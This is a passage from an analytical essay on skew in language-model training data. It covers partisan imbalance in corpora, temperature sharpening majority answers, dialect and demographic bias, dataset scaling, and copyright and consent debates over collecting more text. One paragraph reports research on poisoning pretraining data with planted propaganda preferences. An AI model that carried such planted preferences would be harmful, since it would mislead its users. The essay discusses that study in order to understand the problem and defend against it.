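| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 6.2% | 2.6 |
| Sample answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.6% | 6.3 |
| Preference data (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.3% | 4.5 |

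Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, with ratios from 1.66:1 to 6.29:1. In a test on news articles rated by human experts, the labelling system found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. This error would make the table understate the real imbalance.

The system also labelled about 14% of neutral news articles as partisan, an error that is harder to correct for. Its error rate on ordinary web pages must be lower, since it labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as partisan. But neutral documents are so common that mislabelling even 2% of them would account for about a third of the partisan labels, and nobody knows which way those errors lean.

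As a check, Ceron and colleagues counted documents from news outlets with a known slant. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09% of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20%, but the list had 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, which made some imbalance likely. The direction of the skew still seems fairly reliable, though the exact ratios do not.

Left- and right-leaning documents also covered partly different subjects. Minority rights and renewable energy were prominent on the left, and taxation, gun laws and Christianity on the right. A corpus with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents might therefore still not contain both sides of a given dispute.

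### What a correlation over eight issues can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared the corpora with the models' own answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For each issue, the corpus gets a score

(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. If 80 documents support it and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, reworded each one in many ways and collected 2,160 answers to it. Averaging the answers gave a score on the same scale from −1 to 1.

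The correlation between corpus scores and model scores averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with its own data, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96. Each correlation is quite uncertain because it is based on only eight issues. Falcon 2's correlation of 0.88, for example, had a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.98. The interval for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, included zero.

The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Two people who labelled 200 documents had an average agreement of 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on financial policy.

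A high correlation also doesn't show that a model leans as strongly as a corpus, or that it learned its leaning there. The issues include policies that the left tends to support, such as more social welfare, and policies that it tends to oppose, such as restricting migration. Suppose a corpus scores 0.6 on four policies of the first kind and −0.6 on four of the second, while a model scores 0.1 and −0.1. The correlation is 1, even though the model's scores are close to neutral. Any left-leaning model will correlate well with any left-leaning corpus, even one it wasn't trained on.

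The similarity of the corpora makes it even harder to trace a model's views to its own data. The correlation between the stances of different pretraining corpora averaged 0.96, despite their different filters. If a model's correlation with its own corpus is 0.88, and that corpus has a correlation of 0.96 with another, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

0.88 × 0.96 − √((1 − 0.88²)(1 − 0.96²)) ≈ 0.71.

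The figures are consistent with the models' political leanings coming from their training text, but they would look much the same if all the models had acquired a shared leaning from another source. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result is not causal. Testing for a causal effect would require changing the political balance of a corpus and retraining the model.

Filters changed the strength of some stances, such as support for an open foreign policy, but not the direction of any. A developer who wants a different political balance probably won't get it by switching from one standard filter to another.

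Post-training data contains less political content than pretraining data, but that content is more skewed. About 86% of the partisan documents among Olmo 3's sample answers leaned left, compared with 64% in its main pretraining corpus. On five of the eight issues, the sample answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining corpora did. Their skew matters because they come late in training and show the model directly how an assistant should respond. The base model already leaned in the same direction, so post-training seems to strengthen the lean more than create it. But base models answer less consistently, which could make their opinions look weaker than they are.

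A developer who wants to change a model's lean may find it easier to start with the post-training data. Olmo 3's sample answers take up 3 gigabytes, compared with about 4,000 gigabytes for the main pretraining corpus.

### How sampling exaggerates a majority

A model may learn the frequencies in its corpus correctly and still produce a more lopsided set of answers. When it writes, software picks each token according to the model's probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens and T is the temperature, token i gets the new probability

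pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over all tokens j.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the example about taking off shoes indoors, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.77 and "no" a probability of 0.23. Squaring these gives 0.593 and 0.053, so the probability of "yes" rises to 0.593 / 0.646, or 0.92.

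| Temperature | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

Developers lower the temperature to make models less likely to choose odd words. This usually helps with questions that have one right answer, but on questions of opinion it removes minority views from the model's answers.

The calculation is this simple only when one token decides the answer. Otherwise, a low temperature favours the most common wording, which may not express the most common opinion. For example, the 77% who say yes might use seven different opening words, each with a probability of 0.11, while the 23% who say no all use the same one. A temperature of 0.5 then raises the share of no answers to 38%, and at a temperature of 0 the model always says no.

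### The same answer from many models

Different assistants often give the same answer, even at a temperature of 1. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for a one-word example of each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a vegetable, and also asked them to pick any word. Each model answered each prompt eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, and "serendipity" made up 46% of the words picked without a category.

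For 20 of the categories, earlier research had recorded the first examples that people think of. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers but 36% of people's. The people were American undergraduates in about 2004, so a broader group would probably have varied more. They had also listed as many examples as they could, while the models gave only one. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was countries, where 66% of the students named the United States but the models almost never did.

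Word frequency alone doesn't explain why the models' answers are so concentrated. If models chose answers in proportion to how common each word is in written English, the top answer would have taken 12% on average, not 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers for a vegetable were "potato". Word frequency is a crude stand-in for the corpus, though, because the models' answers should depend on how often people write "carrot" where the context calls for an example of a vegetable.

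Tests on open models suggest that assistants' favourite answers come from pretraining and that post-training makes them dominant. Given about six candidate answers per category, base models already ranked the assistants' favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. But when Parikh sampled answers from the base version of Olmo 3.1 32B, the model gave the favourite only 23% of the time. Training on example answers raised this to 54%, and later stages changed it little. Some of the rise comes from the model learning to answer questions at all.

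Developers can influence how often a model repeats the same answer. DeepSeek v3-0324 and v3.2 come from the same pretrained model, but the first gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and the second in only 7. Users have less control, because 47 of the 105 services Parikh tested did not apply a temperature setting of 0.

Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that more than 70 models repeat themselves and resemble one another on open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same request naturally resemble each other. Between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.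 Neither study collected human answers to the same requests, so we can't say how much uniformity would be unusual.

Schaeffer and colleagues also studied the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time, and found that about 80% of answers from 15 models compared time to a river. But the models also compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher, so they could produce alternatives without retraining. In other tests, changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

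A prompt can also just replace one common answer with another. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Changing the model itself has had modest effects so far. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) compares two ways of steering models towards more original answers, and both reduced repetition and similarity between models by about 2% to 7%.

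None of these tests concerned political or moral opinions. If opinions behave the same way, a view with a small majority in the corpus could become almost the only answer users see.

### Answering as a member of a minority

Users can ask for a minority's view, so it matters how well models give it. An early test, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023), compared nine models' answers to American opinion poll questions with those of 60 demographic groups. The models' default answers differed from the public's about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers somewhat closer to that group's in most cases, but the groups it had represented worst were still represented less well than others.

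Durmus and colleagues extended this to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). By default, the answers of the model they tested were closest to opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking for another country's view changed the answers, sometimes towards stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of its speakers. This is compatible with the results of Waight and colleagues, because they measured how favourable answers are to a government, which can differ from what its citizens tell pollsters.

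*Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants Can Harmfully Misportray and Flatten Identity Groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) compared four models with 3,200 human participants. When a prompt assigned a model an identity, its answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of the group more than the members' own answers, and they varied less. This failure is to be expected when a corpus contains more text about a group than by it. *Population Fidelity* found that models rarely reproduce the differences between groups, which suggests that the problem continues in newer models.

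### Facts and dialects with little text

The effect of scarce text is easier to measure for factual knowledge. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal and colleagues counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

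Facts that appear in many documents might also be easier to learn for other reasons, so the researchers retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to some questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell. Larger models knew more rare facts, but the researchers estimated that closing the gap through scale alone would take an enormous increase. Giving the model a relevant document along with the question helped much more. Assistants that search the web can now retrieve such a document if someone has published the fact.

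The scarcity of text in a language matters less when local institutions publish most of it. Waight and colleagues ran a small test on official vaccination schedules in more than 59 countries and concluded that health authorities can also influence models, especially in languages that few people use outside the country. A user who asks in such a language may benefit from this skew because they need the local schedule.

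With dialects, the problem is often what other people write about the speakers. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and in standard English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted 69% of defendants who used the dialect and 62% of those who used standard English. Post-training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive but had not removed this hidden prejudice.

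In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui and colleagues (2025) report that models also associated German dialect speakers with negative traits. Unlike in the earlier study, naming the speakers as dialect users led to more bias than showing text in their dialect. Post-training may therefore protect groups that developers thought about, such as African Americans, more than groups they didn't. Neither study changed the pretraining text, so neither could separate the effect of scarce dialect text from that of hostile text about its speakers.

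### When scale or post-training narrows a gap

Some gaps shrink as models grow. For *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024), Ali, Panda and colleagues pretrained BERT models with 11 to 110 million parameters on either Common Crawl or Wikipedia. They measured bias in the models' word predictions, then trained them to detect toxic comments and measured bias again.

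In word prediction, bias generally grew with model size, and its form depended on the corpus. Larger models trained on Common Crawl completed sentences about demographic groups more negatively, while larger models trained on Wikipedia linked jobs more strongly to one gender. One would expect this if larger models fit their corpus better, including its prejudices. But when the models were used to detect toxic comments, the rate at which larger ones wrongly flagged harmless text varied less between groups, whichever corpus they had learned from.

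This is probably because the labelled examples for the new task mattered more than the pretraining text, and larger models learned the task better. Models of every size still tended to associate words such as "gay" with toxicity. These models are tiny by current standards, and they classify text rather than write it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that post-training weakened a preference planted in pretraining more in larger models. This seems to conflict with the larger gap between Chinese and English answers in bigger commercial models. The amount and consistency of the text may explain the difference. Later training can easily override a preference that appears in a small part of a corpus, whereas state-coordinated news belongs to a larger body of Chinese writing from which censors have removed much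 of the criticism. Post-training may also do less to correct answers in languages that developers use less. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by giving models the same post-training in Chinese and English and then repeating the questions.

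## Better representation as a reason to collect more text

Models do worst on the facts, languages and dialects for which they have little text. One proposed remedy is to let developers collect more, including text whose authors have not agreed to its use. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model serves people badly when their text is missing from its corpus.
2. Much of the missing text is under copyright or private.
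3. Freer collection would bring it in.
4. Developers should therefore be free to collect it without asking.

The evidence on rare facts and small languages supports the first premise fairly well. The other two depend on why the text is missing. Even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't follow if developers could get the same text with permission.

### A legal case from 2018

The legal scholar Amanda Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argues that copyright pushes developers towards text that is easy to get and unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, which she calls "biased, low-friction data". Her main example is a collection of 1.6 million emails between employees of Enron, an energy company that collapsed during a fraud investigation. A federal regulator put the emails online in 2003, and researchers have used them to train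 spam filters and other systems because former Enron staff are unlikely to sue. The emails are a poor sample of how people in general write.

More respectable free sources have gaps too. When Levendowski wrote, most works in the American public domain dated from before 1923 (the cutoff has since moved to 1931). A model trained only on such works would learn "queer" as a word for strange or as an insult, but not as a word people use for themselves. Wikipedia is also free to reuse, but a 2011 survey found that only 8.5% of its editors were women, and a later reanalysis put the figure at 16.1%.

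Levendowski's solution is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. She thinks training generally passes this test. She also gives four reasons why developers who want less biased systems need copyrighted works: the works would dilute biased material, fill particular gaps, improve accuracy by adding volume, and give small developers quantities of text they could not otherwise obtain. The first two reasons are about reducing bias. The third is about performance, and the fourth is mainly about competition with companies that can afford licences.

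Levendowski's opening example suggests a weakness in the argument, since it shows that professionally edited, copyrighted text can also be biased, as Levendowski accepts. Google, which had licensing deals with news agencies, trained word2vec on news articles. The tool, which learns how words relate to each other, associated men with computer programming and women with homemaking. Fast Forward Labs' *bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017), a response to an early version of the article, found the legal analysis persuasive but the benefits overstated, since recent textbooks may be no less biased than Wikipedia.

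### What companies have told governments

OpenAI made a similar argument in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in December 2023. The company stated that AI tools are at their best when they represent "the full diversity and breadth of human intelligence and experience", and that this takes a large amount of training data and computation. It added that because copyright covers nearly everything people write, including blog and forum posts, it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

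This passage starts with diversity but ends with volume and performance. Another trillion tokens of American news would add volume but little diversity. Needing copyrighted works also doesn't mean needing to use them without their owners' permission. Most openly licensed text is under copyright, and OpenAI itself named licensed text as one of its three main sources of data.

OpenAI added that a corpus of public-domain works more than a century old "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet people's needs today. Levine and colleagues have since run nearly this experiment with talkie, and the result supports OpenAI's claim about people's needs. But few people propose such a corpus, and the more realistic alternative is recent text that developers have permission to use.

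The US Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments for its own inquiry, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Study* page. The introduction to its 2025 report, reprinted by Library Learning Space (2025), describes a common warning that developers cannot practically license the "volume and diversity of content" that cutting-edge systems need. In this warning, diversity matters because it makes a model capable, with no mention of whether the model treats groups fairly. The Copia Institute, a think tank, raised bias more explicitly, recounting on Techdirt that it told the Office that training only on licensed works would produce "a distorted model tainted by bias and inaccuracy".

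Other arguments for permissive rules don't depend on representation. Meta argued in an October 2023 letter that training extracts statistical information from works instead of consuming them, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. OpenAI stressed competition with China in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. Public Knowledge (2023), an American advocacy group, opposed stricter copyright but treated bias as a matter for separate AI regulation.

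Meta has also argued, in a March 2025 court filing quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, that "No individual text materially contributes to the performance of the model." This is in tension with the case for representation, although both claims could be true because many tiny contributions can add up. Meta's claim is least plausible for the underrepresented text that the case for representation is about. If a corpus contains one page about a local dispute in a small language, a second page could make a big difference.

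### Why the text is missing

Copyright is only one of several reasons why a corpus might lack a group's writing.

| Why the text is missing | Would freedom to copy bring it in? | Another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A filter discarded it | No, the developer already had it | Change the filter |
| A publisher charges for it or blocks crawlers | Yes, if the developer can get a copy | Buy a licence |
| It exists only on paper | Only after someone scans it | Pay for scanning |
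| It is in private messages | No, the developer has no access | Ask the writers |
| Nobody has written it down | No | Record or commission it |

Filters probably account for much of the missing text, judging by the audits of C4's blocklist and of quality filters, and new text has to pass them too. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP filtering kept pictures at much higher rates than average from stock-photo sites and from American and British news sites, which may restrict copying. It was more likely to discard material relating to LGBTQ+ people and non-Western countries. If a developer gained the right to copy everything but kept such a filter, the new material would come largely from sources that the corpus already favours.

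Bender, Gebru and colleagues warned in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) that a dataset's size doesn't guarantee its diversity. Access to the internet is uneven and harassment drives some people off large platforms, so a bigger crawl of the same web underrepresents the same people.

Collecting more text from the same kinds of source can still help a group that has some text in them. Suppose the developer in the earlier example collects ten times as many pages, so that the pool contains 9,000 from A and 1,000 from B. After filtering, B's share is still 4.3%, but B now has 40 pages in the corpus instead of 4. This would not help B if those sources contained none of its pages.

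The argument is more persuasive as a defence of what developers already do than as a reason to collect more. If developers needed permission for every page, they would make deals with large publishers first. Nobody would negotiate separately with millions of bloggers and forum users, so the corpus would lose their writing, including much of what minorities write about their own lives. A strict permission rule could therefore make a corpus less representative, as the Copia Institute warned, but removing the existing limits wouldn't necessarily make it more representative.

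### A larger dataset with worse labels

Adding data can also increase bias. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, compared image models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, with models of the same design trained on LAION-2B, which has two billion. These CLIP-style models don't generate text, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

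The test used standardised portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. For each portrait, the model chose the best match among eight captions of the form "A photo of a ...". The captions ended in "human being", "criminal", "suspicious person", "thief" or one of four terms for animals. The table gives results for the largest design. The last two columns show the change in the average probability of each label, in percentage points.

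| Portraits | "Criminal", smaller dataset | "Criminal", larger dataset | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 12.4% | 77.4% | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | 1.9% | 71.2% | −75 | +6 |
| White men | 8.1% | 61.3% | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | 0% | 28.9% | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | 21.2% | 41.3% | −5 | −15 |
| White women | 2.2% | 23.3% | +34 | −56 |

Almost all of the rise for Black men came from the label "suspicious person", so the model trained on less data had mostly been giving these men a different insulting label. The calculation exaggerates small differences. It multiplies the similarity between a portrait and each caption by 100 and uses the result as an exponent, so an advantage of only 0.02 multiplies the odds of a label by e², or about 7.4. A small change can therefore move many portraits from one label to another with a similar meaning.

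Smaller models labelled fewer people as criminals after training on the larger dataset. But in one of them, the rate fell more for white men (from 89.2% to 33.3%) than for Black men (from 99.5% to 79.6%), so the gap between the two groups grew from 10 points to 46.

The datasets differed in filtering as well as size. LAION's builders required a similarity of at least 0.3 between image and caption for the smaller dataset, but only 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that using different labels or a different model could easily reverse the results.

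Other comparisons of these datasets had similar results. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that the larger dataset slightly improved object recognition accuracy while the "criminal" labels multiplied, so better performance didn't mean less bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a comparison in which the larger dataset doubled gender skew and significantly increased racial skew. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* that models trained on more data came closer to how people judge character from faces, including their subtler prejudices. A model with more examples of a society's habits can learn them more accurately, so more text about a group may reinforce a stereotype.

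### Faces collected for fairness

Companies have cited better representation to justify contested collections of face data. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, including IBM's. As Birhane and colleagues recount, error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were below 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million annotated photographs, to help researchers make face recognition fairer and more accurate.

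The photographs came from Flickr, where photographers had shared them under Creative Commons licences. NBC News reported in March 2019 that people in the pictures had not known their images were being used this way. The licences covered copyright, but the people photographed had not agreed to this use. Some later sued under an Illinois law that requires consent for the use of biometric data.

In October 2019, the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had offered people $5 gift cards for scans of their faces. Some of the contractors said they had been told to seek out people with darker skin, including homeless people in Atlanta, and to hide what the scans were for. Google said it wanted a diverse sample so that its phones' face-unlock feature would work for everyone, and it suspended the programme. People who agreed because of a misleading explanation hadn't really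 consented, even though they were paid.

Critics also objected to the aim of better representation. Levendowski cites Nabil Hassein, who argued that, given who controls face recognition, "Black folks won't benefit from it getting better at recognizing us". Many of the people added to a face dataset to make it more representative might prefer that police cameras recognised them less well.

The objection partly applies to text too, although text rarely identifies people as directly as a face does. A model that has learned a dialect well can write it for speakers who ask, but it can also detect the dialect in a letter to a landlord. Authors seldom have a say in this, and Ziems and colleagues note that many don't know their writing is in pretraining data.

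The portraits that Birhane and colleagues used show that diverse data can come from willing people. Everyone pictured had consented, been paid and selected the race and gender they identified with from a list. The set included only 597 people, which is enough to reveal a model's bias but far too few to train a model.

### Who decides, and the cost of being left out

Copyright gives rights to individual authors and publishers. Many Indigenous groups argue that a community should also have authority over data about its people, language and knowledge, a principle called Indigenous data sovereignty. The CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for data use that benefits the community collectively and leaves it in control. On this view, it could be wrong for a company to train on a recording of a traditional story even if it has a valid licence.

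In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading sentences in the Māori language, and about 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to build its own speech-recognition system and declined to give them to outside companies. This shows that a community may want the technology and still refuse open collection.

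Others have sought inclusion. Iceland's government worked with OpenAI to improve GPT-4's Icelandic, in a project announced in March 2023, and volunteers helped to train the model. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, builds datasets and translation systems for African languages. They worry that people will switch to English if software works badly in their own language. The disadvantage of being left out grows as schools, employers and public offices rely more on language models.

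These cases support including a community's text with its participation, but they don't support a general right to collect. Communities can't always give or refuse permission, however. No organisation can speak for everyone who uses African American English, and members of a small community may disagree with its leaders about whether to take part. A developer might have to rely on individual consent in one case and on an established institution in another.

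### Other ways to get the text

In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), the lawyer Maxwell Pritt said that many AI developers, including Meta, already license text on a large scale. The Copyright Alliance (2025), which represents rights holders, argues that licensing doesn't impede AI and that giving people less reason to create new work would harm models more. Both have an interest in licensing, but the existing deals show that it is feasible for large publishers.

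Licensing small writers' work is harder. The U.S. Copyright Office suggests that several collecting societies could each license a different type of work. It advises against a compulsory licence, which would let developers use any work at a fixed price, because the terms can "set practices in stone". A collecting society might represent novelists and journalists well, but a home inspector with a blog probably wouldn't belong to one.

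Repeating a group's existing pages in the training data takes little effort and needs no new permission, but it can't make up for pages that are missing. Commissioning new text adds new facts and opinions, and lets a developer choose the subjects and consult the people concerned.

Openly licensed corpora have performed better than many people expected. The developers of the Common Pile trained two models with seven billion parameters each, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models were competitive with Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation. The Llama models date from 2023, and newer small models trained on many times more text do better, so the result shows what open text can do at a moderate scale but not that it could support a leading model.

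Respecting opt-outs seems to have smaller drawbacks than requiring open licences. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without text from sites that had opted out of AI crawling. General knowledge was almost unaffected, but excluding major publishers reduced performance in specialised areas such as biomedical research. Apertus, a Swiss model from September 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters, was also trained on data filtered to respect opt-outs, including those made after a page was crawled. About 40% of its training text is in languages other than English, of which there are more than a thousand, and its developers report results close to the best among fully open models on multilingual tests. A developer can thus include many more languages while taking less from sites that object, though a site that hasn't opted out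 has not necessarily agreed.

### Where American courts stand

American courts have not settled whether training a generative model on copyrighted text is fair use. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because of weaknesses in the authors' evidence, but wrote that training without permission will often be illegal. He also rejected the suggestion that rulings against developers would stop the technology.

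The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the first appeals court to decide an AI training case ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle whether developers may train generative models on such text. Suits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

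Neither of the California rulings was decided on the basis of bias, and the ROSS case was about copying by a competitor. None of the four fair-use factors is directly about whether the copying would make a model fairer. A court could consider fairness as a public benefit, but a developer would then need to show that the works it copied improved the model's treatment of some group. None of the company submissions described above contains such evidence.

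### Unequal shares and missing text

The argument for collecting more text conflicts with the argument that models tolerate skewed data. In the earlier example about taking off shoes indoors, a strong sign that the writer belonged to B made the model's answers almost the same whether B had written 5% of the corpus or half of it. If real models behave like this, increasing B's share tenfold would barely change the answers for users whose prompts identify their group. The answers would change a lot for other users, but post-training may be able to correct a default answer with much less text. So a developer who tells critics that skew hardly matters because users can steer the model has a weak case for telling regulators that it needs more text to improve representation.

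The two arguments are compatible if models tolerate unequal shares but not missing text. The experiments with filtered medical text support this reading, since even passing mentions of medicine made a big difference. However, the boundary between scarce and missing text is not sharp, and a group can be well represented in general but missing on a particular subject.

Fixing an absence may take fairly little text. In Kandpal and colleagues' study of trivia questions, accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If the gains are that regular, adding 90 documents about a fact with only ten would help as much as adding 9,000 about a fact with 1,000. At an assumed price of ten cents a word, a developer could commission 10,000 documents of 500 words each for $500,000. A trillion tokens, or about 750 billion words, would cost $75 billion at the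 same price.

So the cost of permission is a serious objection for a whole corpus, but much less serious for the text that would most improve representation. A developer who wants to serve a neglected group could first stop discarding its writing, then measure which subjects are still missing, and then license or commission text about them with the group's help. These steps don't require a general right to copy newspapers and bestselling novels, which most corpora already contain in large amounts.

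The case for copying without permission is stronger when a group doesn't control its own writing. For example, a large publisher might own the archive of a defunct local newspaper and refuse to license it, or nobody might be able to trace the heirs of the paper's writers. Better representation would then be a good reason for a narrow exception to copyright, at least if the group's living members wanted the archive included, since otherwise the gap in the corpus would be their own choice.
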